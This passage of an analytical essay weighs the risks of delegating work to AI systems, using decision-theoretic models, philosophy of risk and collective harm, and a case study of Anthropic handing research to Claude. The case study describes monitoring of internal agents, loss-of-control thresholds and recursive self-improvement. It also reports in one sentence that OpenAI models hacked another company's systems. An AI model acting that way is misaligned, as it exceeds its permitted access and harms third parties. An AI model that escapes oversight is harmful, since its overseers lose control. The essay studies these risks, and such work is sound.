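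Not delegating can also raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that without AI defences, a power company has a 3 in a million chance of being where hostile AI systems gain a permanent hold. AI defences cut that chance to 1 in a million, but relying on them adds 0.5 in a million. The *p* in the rule is the risk with delegation minus the risk without it, which here is 1.5 minus 3, or minus 1.5 in a million. This step makes catastrophe less likely, so it would pass the test even with no other benefit.

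### Steps that pass early and fail later

Offices usually start by delegating the tasks where AI helps most and mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 2 million units of value. An office's first step brings 100 units of benefit and has a 1 in a million chance of causing the catastrophe, so its expected harm is 2 units. By the hundredth step, the office has already delegated the tasks where AI helps most and lost most of the staff who could take work back. That step brings 10 units of benefit and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, so its expected harm is 20 units. The harm now exceeds the benefit, even though the step looks much like the 99 before it, all of which were worth taking.

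An early step can pass the test by itself and still be a mistake because of what it leads to. Suppose it brings 10 units of benefit and 4 of expected harm, but makes the office 20 percentage points more likely to take a later step that does 50 units more harm than good. That lowers the early step's expected value by 10 units, from 6 to −4. The office could answer that it will refuse the later step. This is a good answer if it will still be able to refuse, but the early step may cause it to lose the people it would need to do so.

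### When waiting is worth the cost

So far, the choice has been between taking a step and never taking it, but a person could usually also wait a year. Suppose a step brings 100 units of benefit, and there is a 5 percent chance that the AI system has a flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000. Going ahead now is worth 100 − 50 = 50 units, which is better than never taking the step. If waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 10 units, and tests during that year would certainly reveal any flaw, waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 units. If the tests would catch only half of such flaws, waiting is worth 62.75 units, which is still better than going ahead now. If they would catch none, waiting is worth only 40 units, which is worse.

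Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology only when:

gain per year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck with it

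Here *μ* is the current subjective probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if one is going to happen, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. This is the break-even rule applied one year at a time.

In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting sectors would be stuck. Multiplying the three terms gives a yearly chance of 1 in 200. Without a disaster, *μ* falls to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40, when the yearly chance is about 1 in 1,200. Damage ranges across sectors from one to five times a sector's output, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, 3 percent of sectors in the model have adopted it after 20 years and just over three quarters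 after 40.

If the new technology's lead in growth is 1.8 points instead, only 30 percent of sectors should have adopted it after 40 years, and full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption in this model partly because the damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller part of it.

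Firms that count only part of the damage to society adopt too early. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, counting only the square root of that damage moves full adoption of the slower-growing technology from about year 43 to about year 31. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

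The value of waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on a simplifying assumption that the timing of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so people can learn about it without using the technology themselves. Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better, because they can discover the harms and react sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that such learning could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

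People can't learn about a catastrophe from delegation by letting it happen, but they can learn from its smaller precursors, such as the loss of a skill. For example, one hospital's doctors could take back a delegated task every few months to check whether they can still do it. Learning this way requires both using the AI and waiting, since a skill that survives six months may be gone after five years.

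Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back, and it may care less than society does about the harm. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows can get the best worst-case result from a speed limit that it adjusts as it learns. The limit caps how far the firm may scale up in each period but always lets it go slower. Going slower keeps open the chance to stop at a lower level if bad news arrives, and a firm that does so leaves society no worse off than it would have been at the limit. The irreversibility matters because an office that can take a task back as soon as it finds a flaw often loses less by trying the system to learn about it than by waiting.

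Waiting is also useful if people spend the time on productive safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep its monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control below a ceiling while delaying its progress by no more than a year. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the company can do both only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity. A pause in which nobody learns anything can raise the total risk, because the AI systems already in use keep running.

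Bostrom also finds that launching early makes sense if safety improves very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little while people go on dying. The longest waits make sense when safety improves slowly but steadily.

### Ignoring chances below a cut-off

When the possible loss is vast, the break-even rule makes every choice depend on guesses about chances far too small to estimate. Suppose the hospital group counts, as part of the possible loss, 10²⁰ years of healthy life that people might enjoy if they settle other planets. The break-even chance for its 1,000-year benefit is then 1 in 10¹⁷. Nobody could show that the chance of causing a catastrophe is that small for delegating the ranking of emergency patients, or even the sorting of a family's holiday photos, and nobody could show it for refusing to delegate either.

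Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines fanaticism as the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough gain is better than a certain gain of any fixed size. Its best-known illustration is Pascal's Mugging, which Kosonen (2022) retells in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to repay it with a thousand quadrillion happy days. He is almost certainly lying, but if he promises enough, the expected value of paying him is positive.

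Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small chances as zero, whatever is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round them down to zero. Both ignoring tiny chances and taking them into account have unwelcome consequences. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of risky choice must either let tiny chances of enormous payoffs override sure things, sometimes pass up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

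Ignoring chances below some cut-off would make it easy to defend delegation one step at a time. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, and each of 10,000 delegation steps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. Every step passes, but together they carry a risk of about 10 percent (9.5 percent if the risks are independent, and exactly 10 if the steps share one hidden threshold). Say each step brings 4 units of benefit and the catastrophe would do a million units of harm. The expected harm of a step is then 10 units, so even the first step fails the break-even rule. With the cut-off, people take all 10,000 steps, gain 40,000 units, and accept an expected loss of roughly 100,000.

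The cut-off also gives people a reason to divide their decisions. A step with a 1 in 5,000 chance is above it, but an agency that splits the step into ten equal parts, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance, can ignore them all. Splitting the step gives no such advantage under the break-even rule, because each part has a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the expected harm. A small chance of this kind is also quite different from the mugger's. His story is almost certainly false, whereas the chance of losing control in this example is 10 percent and looks negligible only because it is spread over 10,000 decisions. Coarse evidence doesn't justify ignoring the risk either, since people may have better grounds for estimating the total than for estimating any one step.

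In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) raise this problem for risk regulation, where a risk small enough to ignore is called *de minimis*. They argue that anyone who uses a cut-off must apply it either locally or globally. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of a death below 1 in 100. A new chemical gives each person a one in a million chance of dying, so the chance of a death in a town of 1,000 people is 1 in 1,000. If the cut-off is applied town by town, all 10,000 such towns in the country may ignore the chemical, although it will kill about ten people. To avoid this result, the regulator has to apply the cut-off globally, considering everyone who will ever be exposed and every other chemical that anyone is likely to introduce. They think no real regulator could do that, and a cut-off that requires it saves no effort.

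Their other objection applies to any rule that ignores small risks completely. Two paints for a playground might be identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer. If that risk is below the cut-off, the rule treats the paints as equally good, but the safe one is obviously better. Similarly, a benefits agency using a cut-off could be indifferent between two AI systems that cost the same and work equally well, even though staff can switch one of them off more reliably.

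One reply is that ignoring risks below a cut-off can be useful even if it isn't strictly rational. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to Aven and Seif, who defend the idea as a helpful perspective for handling risk in practice. That seems fair for a single office deciding what to investigate, which need not commission a study every time someone lets an AI system format a spreadsheet. But the cut-off saves effort only because someone else, such as a regulator, is tracking the combined risk of all those small uses.

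Another reply changes what the cut-off measures. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* proposes that people ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. On that view, a person might ignore the chance that a letter-writing program seizes control of an army, but would find it harder to ignore the chance that an office forgets how to do work it has not done for ten years, because that would not be abnormal.

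### Applying the cut-off to whole plans

A natural repair is to apply the cut-off to a whole plan instead of to each step. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce an overall risk. If a driver has a 1 in 5 million chance of dying on each trip and makes 50,000 trips in her life, her lifetime risk is 1 percent. That is high enough to justify wearing a seatbelt, though she might ignore the risk if she considered each trip separately. Likewise, people who considered all 10,000 delegation steps together would see a risk of about 10 percent and could not ignore it.

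It is difficult to decide which steps belong to the plan. Ten steps by one benefits agency carry a combined risk of 1 in 10,000, while 10,000 steps across the country carry a thousand times as much. If each agency may count only its own steps, all of them can ignore a risk that their country should not ignore. If the plan includes everyone's steps, each agency must forecast what the others will do for years to come, which is the global half of Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma. How finely people divide the outcomes raises a similar problem. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payout is so improbable that a simple probability cut-off would exclude them all. Someone could likewise divide the catastrophe by the day on which it might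 happen and ignore the risk on each day.

Kosonen discusses a version that avoids this in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Under tail discounting, a person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extreme ends. Suppose the catastrophe is the worst outcome, with a chance of 10 percent if an agency holds back and 10.001 percent if it takes one more step. Removing the worst 0.01 percent from each option leaves 9.99 and 9.991 percent. The step still adds 0.001 percentage points, although that increase alone would fall far below the cut-off. An agency can therefore dismiss the catastrophe only if its total chance, including the risk from everyone else's steps, is tiny.

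Kosonen says that tail discounting also handles cases like the two paints, but its big problem is that a person who uses it can end up paying for something she could have kept for free. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that discounting small chances more generally has this problem. Such discounting violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

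Suppose a ministry ignores any chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and a supplier offers it a contract to put an AI system in charge of the power grid if there is a severe drought. The chance of such a drought is 1 in 100, and handing over the grid during one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000, so the ministry ignores the danger and signs the contract for its benefits. When the drought comes, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, which the ministry can't ignore, so it pays the supplier a fee to cancel. It could have kept the grid in human hands for free by not signing.

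The ministry could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to honour the contract whatever happens, but it would then have to run a risk that it considers unacceptable at the time. Kosonen examines several such ways to avoid the problem and concludes that it still makes discounting small chances less plausible. An agency that uses the break-even rule would not change its mind like this, because the drought multiplies both the expected benefit and the expected harm of the handover by 100.

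Limits on risk can still be useful if they cover a definite total. The AI Futures Project gives the example of letting each leading AI company run at most a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. That risk is far too large to ignore, and it adds up over the months, just as risk adds up over steps when each step has its own cut-off. A company that stayed at 1 percent for the 30 months that Gan allows for development would run a total risk of about 26 percent. Whoever sets the monthly limit therefore has to decide how long it will apply and whether the benefits are worth the total risk.

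## Deciding whether a step that only carries a risk is harmful

Most steps that fail the break-even rule will still not trigger a catastrophe. A water company might let an AI system run its pumps even though the expected harm outweighs the benefit. Twenty years later, the pumps work, the company could still take back control of them, and its customers have never thought about it. We may want to say both that the company did no harm and that it should not have taken the chance.

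### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Philosophers call this a pure risk, meaning one that never leads to the harm it threatens and that the people exposed never know about. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that imposing such a risk can itself be a harm. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Finkelstein holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who imposes one damages that interest and leaves them worse off, even if nothing follows. On her view, the company harmed people on the day it handed over the pumps. This harm would add to *g*, the harm that a step is certain to do, because people would suffer it whether or not the step crossed the threshold.

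Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, under which people sue for compensation. If a risk counted as a harm, many more people could sue.

Stephen Perry (not Adar's co-author) objected that people can want almost anything, so some may not mind a given risk. One could count only the wishes of a fully informed person, but John Oberdiek points out that the risk then disappears, because someone who knew everything would know whether the pumps were going to cause a catastrophe and would care only about that. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks Finkelstein can answer both objections. On the first, if a good life consists in getting what one wants, the theory is right to imply that a person who doesn't mind a risk loses nothing by it. On the second, a person can know all the odds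 before a decision without knowing how it will turn out.

Bowen's own objection is harder to answer. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes. The snow does him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. Similarly, people usually want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid the harm, so if the harm never comes, being at risk has not harmed them. A few people may want safety for its own sake, but then the company would have harmed only them, even though it put everyone else at just as serious a risk.

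Rowe asks how a chance alone could affect a person. He imagines that Beth aims a gun at Adam without his knowledge and connects it to a machine that spins twenty numbered balls and fires the gun if number 13 comes out. A perfect predictor who knows all the causes foresees that 13 won't come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does not harm him. In another case, Beth loads a blank by mistake and believes that Adam has a 1 in 6 chance of dying. That risk exists only in her mind, so it can't affect his interests.

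In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson (2024) replies that an objective risk is what an ideal reasoner would believe if they knew as many of the relevant facts as possible. Such a risk depends on facts outside anyone's mind, as temperature does. Hot weather can make running unsafe for Beth even if she hasn't seen a thermometer, and a heart condition can damage her interest in safety even if it never troubles her. If perfect prediction is possible in Rowe's first case, the ideal reasoner would make the same prediction, so Adam faced no risk and the case does not show that risks are harmless.

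This reply helps less with delegation. If the threshold is at step 400, an ideal reasoner who could work that out would know that step 37 does not cross it. Step 37 looked risky only because people didn't know where the threshold was. If the danger depends on future shocks or on choices other people have yet to make, even an ideal reasoner might be unsure, and Stefánsson's argument would apply. Zhou defends an account like Finkelstein's in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but acknowledges that the dominant view is still that exposure to a risk does not by itself harm anyone. Bowen's point about Dan is a good reason to accept the dominant view.

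Oberdiek gives another argument that risks are harms. Risks take away safe options, and people need a range of good options to run their own lives. A trap on a path, for example, removes the option of walking there safely, even for someone who never goes that way. Bowen objects that this cannot explain why it is wrong to endanger a baby, who has no such life to run yet. Delegation does often remove options. If the water company dismissed its last pump operators, nobody could choose to have the pumps run by hand. That loss would be certain and already counts as graded harm, but it would not make the small chance of catastrophe a harm as well.

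### Harmless and still wrong

In Bowen's main example, a woman enters her sleeping housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with her, and never does it again. No bullet fires and the housemate never finds out. Bowen denies that the risk harmed the housemate, but thinks everyone should agree that the act matters morally. Rowe also allows that imposing a risk can be wrong, though he thinks it is less objectionable if the risk is not itself a harm. According to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, separate from the right not to be harmed, although attempts to define it run into notorious puzzles.

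The triggering argument explains why the act is wrong without relying on such a right. Venkatesh (2023) observes in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that even if acts are judged only by the difference they make, pulling the trigger of a revolver with one loaded chamber can be wrong, because the expected difference is bad.

But this reasoning also condemns acts that usually turn out well. Kagan starts from the worry that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, condemns an act only when it makes a difference. In his butcher example, the buyer will most likely add nothing to the butcher's order, yet the expected harm still counts against her purchase. Similarly, if a delegation step had a 1 in a million chance of being pivotal, the person who took it could almost always say afterwards that it had done no damage.

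G. E. Moore thought that people ought to do whatever actually has the best results, so he would find no fault with a step that brought a benefit and triggered no catastrophe, unless another option would have been better. Frank Jackson argued that people should go by expected results instead, using an example roughly like this one. An agency must choose among three AI suppliers. It knows that one is adequate, one is excellent and one is ruinous, but it can't tell which of the last two is which. The agency should plainly choose the adequate supplier, even though that supplier is certain not to be the best.

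*Consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do and ought to try* offers a compromise in which people ought to do what is actually best, but ought to try to do what is best in expectation. In practice, someone who has yet to decide should act the same way under this view as under Jackson's, because she cannot know the results in advance.

If "wrong" means wrong given what the person had reason to believe, there are four cases:

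| | The step triggers nothing | The step triggers the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit outweighs expected harm | Neither harmful nor wrong | Harmful but not wrong |
| Expected harm outweighs benefit | Wrong but not harmful | Harmful and wrong |

(The table leaves out graded harm, which a step can do without triggering anything.)

Suppose a thousand companies each take a step like the water company's, and the threshold turns out to lie well beyond all of them. No single step was harmful, because none left anyone worse off, but every step was objectionable, because each company ran a risk that its benefit did not justify. Even after a catastrophe, it can be nearly true that no single step was harmful, if people went so far past the threshold that leaving out any one step would only have delayed the catastrophe slightly. Showing that a step changed nothing therefore doesn't show that it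 was right to take it.

### Helping without making a difference

Other steps pass the break-even rule easily. Suppose a school lets an AI system draw up its timetable, which saves the deputy head 100 hours a year. If the chance that this step is pivotal is 1 in 10¹⁵, and the catastrophe would mean the loss of 160 billion years of healthy life, the expected harm is 0.00016 years, or about an hour and a half. The triggering argument gives her no good reason to keep doing the timetable herself, though some philosophers think she may still have one.

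Nefsky thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) sets out two conditions for this. It must be possible for the outcome to fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in the relevant way, and for it to occur at least partly because enough of them do. Asker illustrates the limits of the idea with passengers who bail out a sinking ship with buckets. If infallible pumps are going to start just in time to save the ship anyway, the bailing is superfluous, even though it may be part of what saves the ship.

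The deputy head's work seems to meet both conditions. People might stay in charge of AI partly because they kept enough tasks in human hands, or lose control partly because they kept too few. She therefore has a reason to go on making the timetable herself, however unlikely this one task is to decide the outcome. She would not have that reason if a treaty were certain to stop delegation in time whatever schools did, because she would then be like a passenger on the ship with pumps.

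Nefsky's account would replace the chance of being pivotal with the requirement that the outcome is still open. That makes it useful against someone who says their step is almost certainly far from any threshold. But the two conditions hold for a school timetable as well as for a national power grid, and they don't show how much more important it is to keep people in charge of the grid. Nefsky wants the reason to be strong enough that a minor convenience can't easily outweigh it. Asker argues that her account doesn't provide a reason that strong in all the cases it should cover. In the school's case, the reason also has to be weighed against 100 hours of a teacher's time each year. It is better to add helping to the triggering argument, which is still needed to compare one step with another.

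### Causing harm together with others

Spiekermann also considers sets of acts that are just large enough for someone to notice their combined effect. If a torture victim notices two extra notches but never one, any two torturers form such a set. A torturer who turns the dial adds to the expected harm, in Spiekermann's sense, as long as there is some chance that the others in such a set will all turn theirs and some chance that none of them will.

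Suppose people in a county would not notice if one school lost its timetabler, but would notice if five did, because too few would be left to cover an emergency. The school's step belongs to many possible groups of five. On Spiekermann's approach, the step adds to the expected harm while the other schools are undecided. It does not if the other schools have all signed contracts they cannot leave, just as he thinks the last torturer may turn her dial when the other 999 have already turned theirs. A school with the only timetabler left in the county would not have that permission, because losing her would be noticeable by itself.

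Spiekermann offers only a sketch, and he does not say how to divide the harm among the members of a set. If each of five schools counted the entire loss, they would count it five times. Jonathan Glover's principle of divisibility would assign each school a fifth. Spiekermann finds Glover's argument for the principle weak, but a fifth is also the average loss per school, which is already part of the triggering argument. Spiekermann's proposal adds most where harm consists only in what people feel. A loss of control can be real before anyone notices it, so there is less need to group steps to explain how one of them could matter. The proposal also covers only harm that grows gradually, not harm with tipping points.

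### Complicity

Someone might object that the timetable makes the school a participant in the general handover to AI. Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, holds that people share responsibility for what they do together when each intends to do her part in a joint project. Suppose two friends have a picnic, and one ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks she may still owe the gardener an apology or help with the damage.

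The deputy head doesn't intend to play a part in ending human control, just as most drivers don't intend to change the climate. At most, Kutz's view would give her a reason to join an organised effort to prevent the catastrophe, if there were one. As the picnic example shows, being accountable for something is different from having done wrong. Kutz's view could supplement the triggering argument by explaining who should help repair the damage afterwards, but it does not establish that she should refuse the software.

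In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) instead ties blame to a person's attitude. Someone is to blame for an outcome if and only if a poor quality of will toward it was among its causes. On this view, a deputy head who helped to cause a catastrophe would be hard to blame if she had made sure that she could take the timetable back, but she might share the blame if she had never cared whether anybody could.

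In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson doubts that a simple appeal to complicity can distinguish seriously wrong acts from ordinary ones. Oil companies routinely violate important moral constraints, and almost everything people buy depends on oil. If that connection were enough to make a purchase wrong, almost every purchase would be wrong. By the same reasoning, the school would be complicit even if it made its timetable with pencil and paper, because its bank and electricity supplier may have delegated far more to AI than the school ever will.

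Budolfson proposes that the reason against an act depends on how essential harm is to it. This test would distinguish the timetable from a contract that forbids anyone to overrule an AI system, because the contract's terms themselves take away people's control. The test could supplement the triggering argument when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but it would miss the danger in a long series of steps that each look harmless.

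### Fair shares

Garrett Cullity, whose view Nefsky also examines, argues that when people have a collective duty to prevent a harm, it is unfair for some of them to leave the work to the others. Suppose forty schools agree to keep one trained timetabler each, so that they can cover for one another when the software fails. A school that agreed but kept no timetabler would be treating the other thirty-nine unfairly, even if their timetablers were very likely to be enough.

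Without such an agreement, the objection is much weaker. Cullity accepts that nobody takes advantage of others by declining to start a collective effort, so on his view, the first school to delegate would not be acting unfairly if no school was trying to hold back. Nefsky adds that useless work cannot be anyone's fair share. She imagines a man with the strength of a two-year-old among people pushing a car uphill. His pushing would not make the work easier for the others or get the car there sooner, so fairness gives him no reason to push, though it may give him a reason to help in some other way.

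Fairness therefore cannot replace the triggering argument, because we first have to know whether holding back would do any good. It can help us decide who should hold back when not everyone needs to. If the county needs only ten trained timetablers, the expected harm may be the same whichever ten schools keep one. It would then be fairer for the schools to take turns, or for the other thirty to share the cost.

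## Assessing the handover of AI research to AI systems

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, provides a real example of delegation because it publishes figures on how much of its research it has handed to Claude. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. If each percentage point counts as one delegation step, Anthropic took about 25 steps in six months, or roughly one a week.

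Delegating AI research has a more obvious feedback loop than delegating X-ray reading. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a loop in which Claude would do more of the research, so the next model would arrive sooner and do even more. Each time, people would have less time to check a model before it helped build its successor. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point and that RSI is not inevitable.

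### How Anthropic builds the index

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution and deploys it without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August and none at AL5. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so Claude was working closely with people on at least another 64 percent.

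Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. A Claude model may be a poor judge of how much another Claude model contributed. A constant error would make the estimated level of contribution wrong but leave the rise about right. But if the models rated the same contribution higher in August than in February, that change explains part of the rise. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

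At AL4, humans supervise AI systems without reading everything they do. About 30,000 AI agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. According to Mint, a monitoring system checks each action before the agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and a person sees about 50 of them. Staff also direct agents as they work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

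In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August figure of 26 percent. If that share kept rising by a percentage point a week, it would have been about 40 percent by early December. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for either projection.

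### Two invented beliefs about the threshold

Nobody has measured the chance that this handover ends in a permanent loss of control, so the two beliefs compared here are hypothetical. One person thinks there is a 5 percent chance that control is lost once AI systems do more than some threshold share of the research, and she considers every threshold from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Another person also gives a 5 percent chance, but thinks the threshold would be between 80 and 100 percent, because until then people will do enough of the research to notice trouble and stop.

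| Where the 5 percent lies | Chance for the next point after 26 | Chance for each point above 80 | Chance that a threshold is still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 3.7% |
| Evenly from 80 to 100 | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |

(The hazard rises slightly as safe points go by, but too little to matter here.)

Of the two people, the one who sees no danger in handing over the next point is more worried about the whole sequence. If one point is handed over each week from August 2026, she could approve every one for about a year. From September 2027, she would consider each further point five times as risky as the other person does. By then, she would have to persuade a company to stop doing something that had gone well 80 times.

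The 26 points already passed may not have been safe either. Of these, 25 came within six months. If the damage from crossing the threshold takes a year to appear, the clean record since February is no evidence that those points were safe, and with the risk spread evenly across all points, there is a 1.25 percent chance that one of the 25 has already crossed the threshold.

### Whether the share is the right quantity

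Delegation transfers work that people did before, so a one-point rise in AI's share of work isn't always a delegation step. Suppose people lead 74 tasks and Claude leads 26. If Claude takes on 26 new tasks, its share rises to 52 out of 126, or 41 percent, but people still lead the same 74 tasks. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measuring the fraction of work done by AI for a similar reason, which is that having AI changes what work a company does.

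Points also differ in how much authority they represent. One might cover tidying up charts, and another deciding which safeguards a new model needs. Moving a single kind of work from AL4 to AL5 would remove the supervisor, which could matter more for control than ten more points at AL4.

If the danger is that research will advance faster than people can check it, its speed may be a better quantity to track than the share done by AI. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent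 of the current acceleration. He also reports that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust.

Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. So research could double in pace while Claude led perhaps a third of it. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The later findings support that criticism and count against the belief that nothing dangerous can happen below 80 percent. They don't refute that belief, because research can speed up without becoming uncontrolled.

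Anthropic's safety policy draws a line based on the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the line is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. This line is a trigger for precautions, not the threshold at which people lose control. In August, Anthropic believed that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the line. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the line, based on the models it expected rather than those it had observed (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written,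 with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the line.

The people with the best data took about three months to decide whether they had crossed a threshold they had defined themselves. The threshold for losing control has no agreed definition in terms of anything they measure. A claim to know that it is far off therefore deserves little confidence.

### Whether Anthropic could take the work back

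Both OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that they could hold back training. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in the summer after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the autumn, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

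Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can audit the new one. It still accepts that the company moved something, because a prospectus filed in October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. New products continued to come out during the delay.

These pauses are good evidence that managers can still direct the work, but much weaker evidence that people could do it themselves, because a company can stop training one model while older ones keep writing its code. Anthropic came closer to reversing a delegation step when it delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It has also promised to wait 14 days after training each such model before using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. But staff can use older models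 during the wait, so even 90 days would not show whether they could work without AI. Anthropic could test this by taking a sample of the tasks that Claude now leads and having people do them without AI help.

Anthropic could probably still take research work back from its AI systems, but only by accepting far slower research than its competitors. Business Today reports that the total hours worked by agents passed those worked by people in March 2026, and junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27 percent to 9 percent. Staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that figure comes from informal polls and is probably too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that speeding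 up staff about fivefold would be enough to double the pace of progress, and METR found no more than a doubling. Even if the difference is only fivefold, taking the work back would mean giving up four fifths of what each person gets done.

### Whether a rival would take the step anyway

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Anthropic stopped at 26 percent, another company would very likely go further.

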